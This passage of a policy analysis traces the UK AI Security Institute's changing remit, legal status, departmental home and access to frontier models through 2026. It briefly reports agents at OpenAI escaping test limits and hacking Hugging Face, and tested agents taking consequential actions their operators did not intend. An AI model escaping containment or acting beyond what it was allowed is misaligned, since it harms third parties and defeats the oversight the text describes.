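Labour won the July 2024 election with a plan for frontier AI that went further than Sunak's. Its manifesto committed the party to binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, as Ritchie recalls in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. In the King's Speech that month, the government undertook only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and listed no AI bill. In November Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, said the coming law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The government's January 2025 reply to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee repeated the promise of a statutory footing.

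By December 2026, Labour had fulfilled neither its promise to require companies by law to hand over their models for testing nor its promise to establish the institute in statute. Parliament could do either without the other.

### What changed with the name

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications. The same day he wrote with more detail to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (Kyle, 2025). Neither document mentions the legislation that the government had promised her committee a month earlier.

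The table sets his account of the institute's work beside the 2023 command paper's.

| Subject | DSIT, November 2023 | Kyle, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Among the first subjects for testing | Still a priority |
| Cyber-attacks | Among the first subjects | Still a priority |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not among the first subjects | New criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office |
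| Bias and discrimination | Among the first subjects | Outside the remit, left to other DSIT programmes |
| Freedom of speech | Not among the first subjects | Outside the remit |
| Privacy, manipulation, trust in democratic institutions | Among the first subjects | No mention |
| Loss of control over AI systems | Among the first subjects | A future risk that the government cannot ignore |
| Models to test | Advanced systems, including open-source ones | Models from any country, open or closed |

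The clearest loss was the institute's work on bias. Kyle said that DSIT would deal with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge grant scheme and its work on AI assurance, which helps organisations adopt AI responsibly. Neither is a substitute for testing frontier models before release, and DSIT lasted only another seventeen months.

The security partners Kyle named were the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the Ministry of Defence's research arm), the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. The taskforce already had a link to the security agencies in 2023, when the director of GCHQ sat on its advisory board. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from". He said American companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, but Britain needed to scrutinise everybody's models.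 He did not name China, though the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open model a few weeks earlier.

The work on loss of control continued. Kyle cited the international report led by Yoshua Bengio, which warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute's May 2025 research agenda was also broader than the Munich announcement. It kept control and alignment, and still included research on how AI influences people and how well society can withstand its effects. Some of the 2023 work on societal harm therefore continued under other headings, but the work on bias did not.

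Critics could fairly argue that ministers narrowed the remit for political reasons. Three days before Munich, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and the new Trump administration was hostile to work on bias. Kyle's choice of exclusions fits this reading. DSIT had never listed freedom of speech as a subject for the institute, so ruling it out did not change the institute's work, but it answered a complaint that American conservatives often made about AI safety. Kyle gave "public expectations" as one reason for the change.

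The government replied that the new name described the priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is wrong as a description of the remit, because the command paper had included bias and the taskforce had already tested a model for it. It may be more accurate about where most of the staff's effort went. The timing raises suspicion about the motive, but there was also a respectable reason for the change, which is that several other public bodies can study biased software but very few can study whether a model helps someone to make a nerve agent.

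### A permanent body that a prime minister can move

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and almost at once broke up DSIT, the department that housed the institute. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July, science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Telecoms and online safety went to the culture department. AI strategy and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

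Burnham did not need a vote in Parliament on the institute to do this, and he could have merged it with another body in the same way. His fact sheet also announced a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government to run overall AI strategy. It is unrelated to the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, despite the similar name.

In the House of Lords, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko asked how the institute would keep up its momentum. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports his estimate that such a reorganisation takes twelve months, or three generations of frontier models. Ruth Anderson, answering for the government, pointed to Kanishka Narayan's promotion, which would give Britain an AI minister who attended Cabinet. Her answer addressed AI's rank in government but not the delay Tarassenko had raised.

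Anderson also said the institute would be part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, whereas the fact sheet has it moving to the Cabinet Office. These are compatible because the new Office includes the core of the Cabinet Office. Later documents also link the institute to the Cabinet Office, which issued Narayan's September statement on the institute's work and announced a senior appointment there on 23 September in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, but its own website was out of date in December 2026 and still placed it in DSIT, under the old department's logo.

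The September appointment changed the institute's leadership. Jade Leung, who had come from OpenAI in 2023, was giving up two full-time jobs for personal reasons, as the institute's chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI. She became vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. Within ten weeks, the institute had acquired a new parent department and lost a full-time technical leader who had helped to build it.

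*Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, by Dunlop at the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake. Restructuring can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity, and DSIT had only just got through the disruption of its own creation. She also noted that the AI minister now worked across two departments, neither of which had the Government Digital Service. Most of these points are about AI policy in general. The move had at least one advantage for the institute, which now sat much closer to the prime minister.

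It also made parliamentary oversight less straightforward. The select committee that published the most thorough report on frontier AI that autumn scrutinises the business department, which the institute is not part of.

### Whether the law should give the state access to models

The argument over legal powers grew sharper in 2026 because the institute's voluntary access to models began to look unreliable. In June a minister told the Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to the transcript on the Westminster Brief website. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report with Burnham in the Commons. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert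 warns of catastrophe* describes the exchange.

It then emerged that the institute's access to new models depended on the US government as well as the companies. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release. It had withdrawn that request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If the 2025 change of name was meant to please Washington, it had not secured the institute's access to these models.

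In July, several OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah's Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what rules obliged companies to report such incidents.

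The institute had an accident of its own that summer. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend. The institute's researchers had deliberately given their agents internet access. The institute stopped the work, investigated and published its findings. It is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet use. Narayan thought that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented all the incidents. This is more reassuring about the technology than about the people running the tests, who at the institute were government specialists in this risk.

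On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to cover the whole AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. This body would be much broader than the institute and would cover the questions of discrimination that Kyle had removed from the institute's remit.

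The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the fullest case for legislation on 18 November, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Liam Byrne, a former Labour minister, chairs the committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. It admired the institute and said that voluntary cooperation had made the institute's work possible. But it argued that cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that it will learn of an incident, or that a company will act if the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does.

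The committee found ten gaps in British arrangements. They include the lack of any statutory power to get access to models, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, of compulsory incident reporting and of a power to stop a release. The committee also wanted controls on what companies do with a model internally before anyone outside has seen it. The Bletchley agreement focused on release and largely did not cover internal use.

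The committee held that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide how much risk is acceptable. It described the institute as a centre of expertise and not a regulator. That division makes sense because acceptable risk is a political question, and voters cannot remove the institute's researchers if they dislike the answer. The committee also proposed a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, since detailed rules alone would quickly become outdated.

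Ministers had kept their options open all year. In May, according to Westminster Brief, an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, and the minister pointed to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. In September, Narayan (2026) told Byrne that "the full range of potential interventions" was under consideration. By 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, was telling Parliament that the country could not rely solely on the companies to assess the risks of their own products.

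Some days later the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, the state will have a legal power to access AI models for the first time, but ministers will still have to decide the institute's role.

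The government's formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* was not due until January 2027, but the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a fairly clear answer on the BBC on 6 December. He said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because Britain might then lose access to the best models. He also thought that no single country could pass such a law. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that officials feared for the institute's early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. That access is valuable, as the institute had recently found that two OpenAI tools could defeat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

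Reynolds has a point about leverage. The committee acknowledged that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond British jurisdiction. Byrne answered that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. That is true, and a company that stayed away would lose British customers, but both sides can only guess how it would weigh that loss against the cost of complying. A British statute would also not have overridden the White House's request in 2026. An American developer might have had to choose between its own government and a British regulator, and it would probably have obeyed its own government.

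The objection has two weaknesses, though. Britain had already lost some access under the voluntary system, so keeping that system does not remove the risk Reynolds described. And his argument concerns duties on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so it gives no reason to oppose an Act that only established the institute, set out its purpose and required ministers to come to Parliament before closing it. Labour promised a statutory footing in January 2025, but the later dispute over regulation has drawn attention away from that promise.

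Ritchie, who favours regulation, argues that events since the manifesto have strengthened the case for binding rules. In 2024 that case rested on what AI might one day do, but by 2026 Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. This is a persuasive argument for urgency, but it does not show whether Britain can enforce rules alone.

### The letter of November 2026

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They did not know how far this would go, or whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement. They concluded that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they called this conclusion highly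 uncertain. They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof the methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

DSIT had described this job in 2023 as minimising surprise. The next day, Burnham read from the letter to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons select committees, and he published it that afternoon. He set out four principles for an international agreement, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also gave the institute new work. It would publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and other countries could call on its expertise.

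Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed his committee's report, but asked whether the companies would go along with them. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham answered that he had spoken to the leading companies and that some wanted governments to intervene. He did not say that any had agreed to the principles.

In the same session, transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Labour prime minister credited Sunak with founding the institute and called it "a global asset". Burnham had also just based a change in his own policy on the institute's advice, which is stronger evidence of support than praise for a retired opponent. The Liberal Democrat leader had asked about the institute's access to models in September, and Conservative MPs sat on the committee that wanted its work protected and strengthened.
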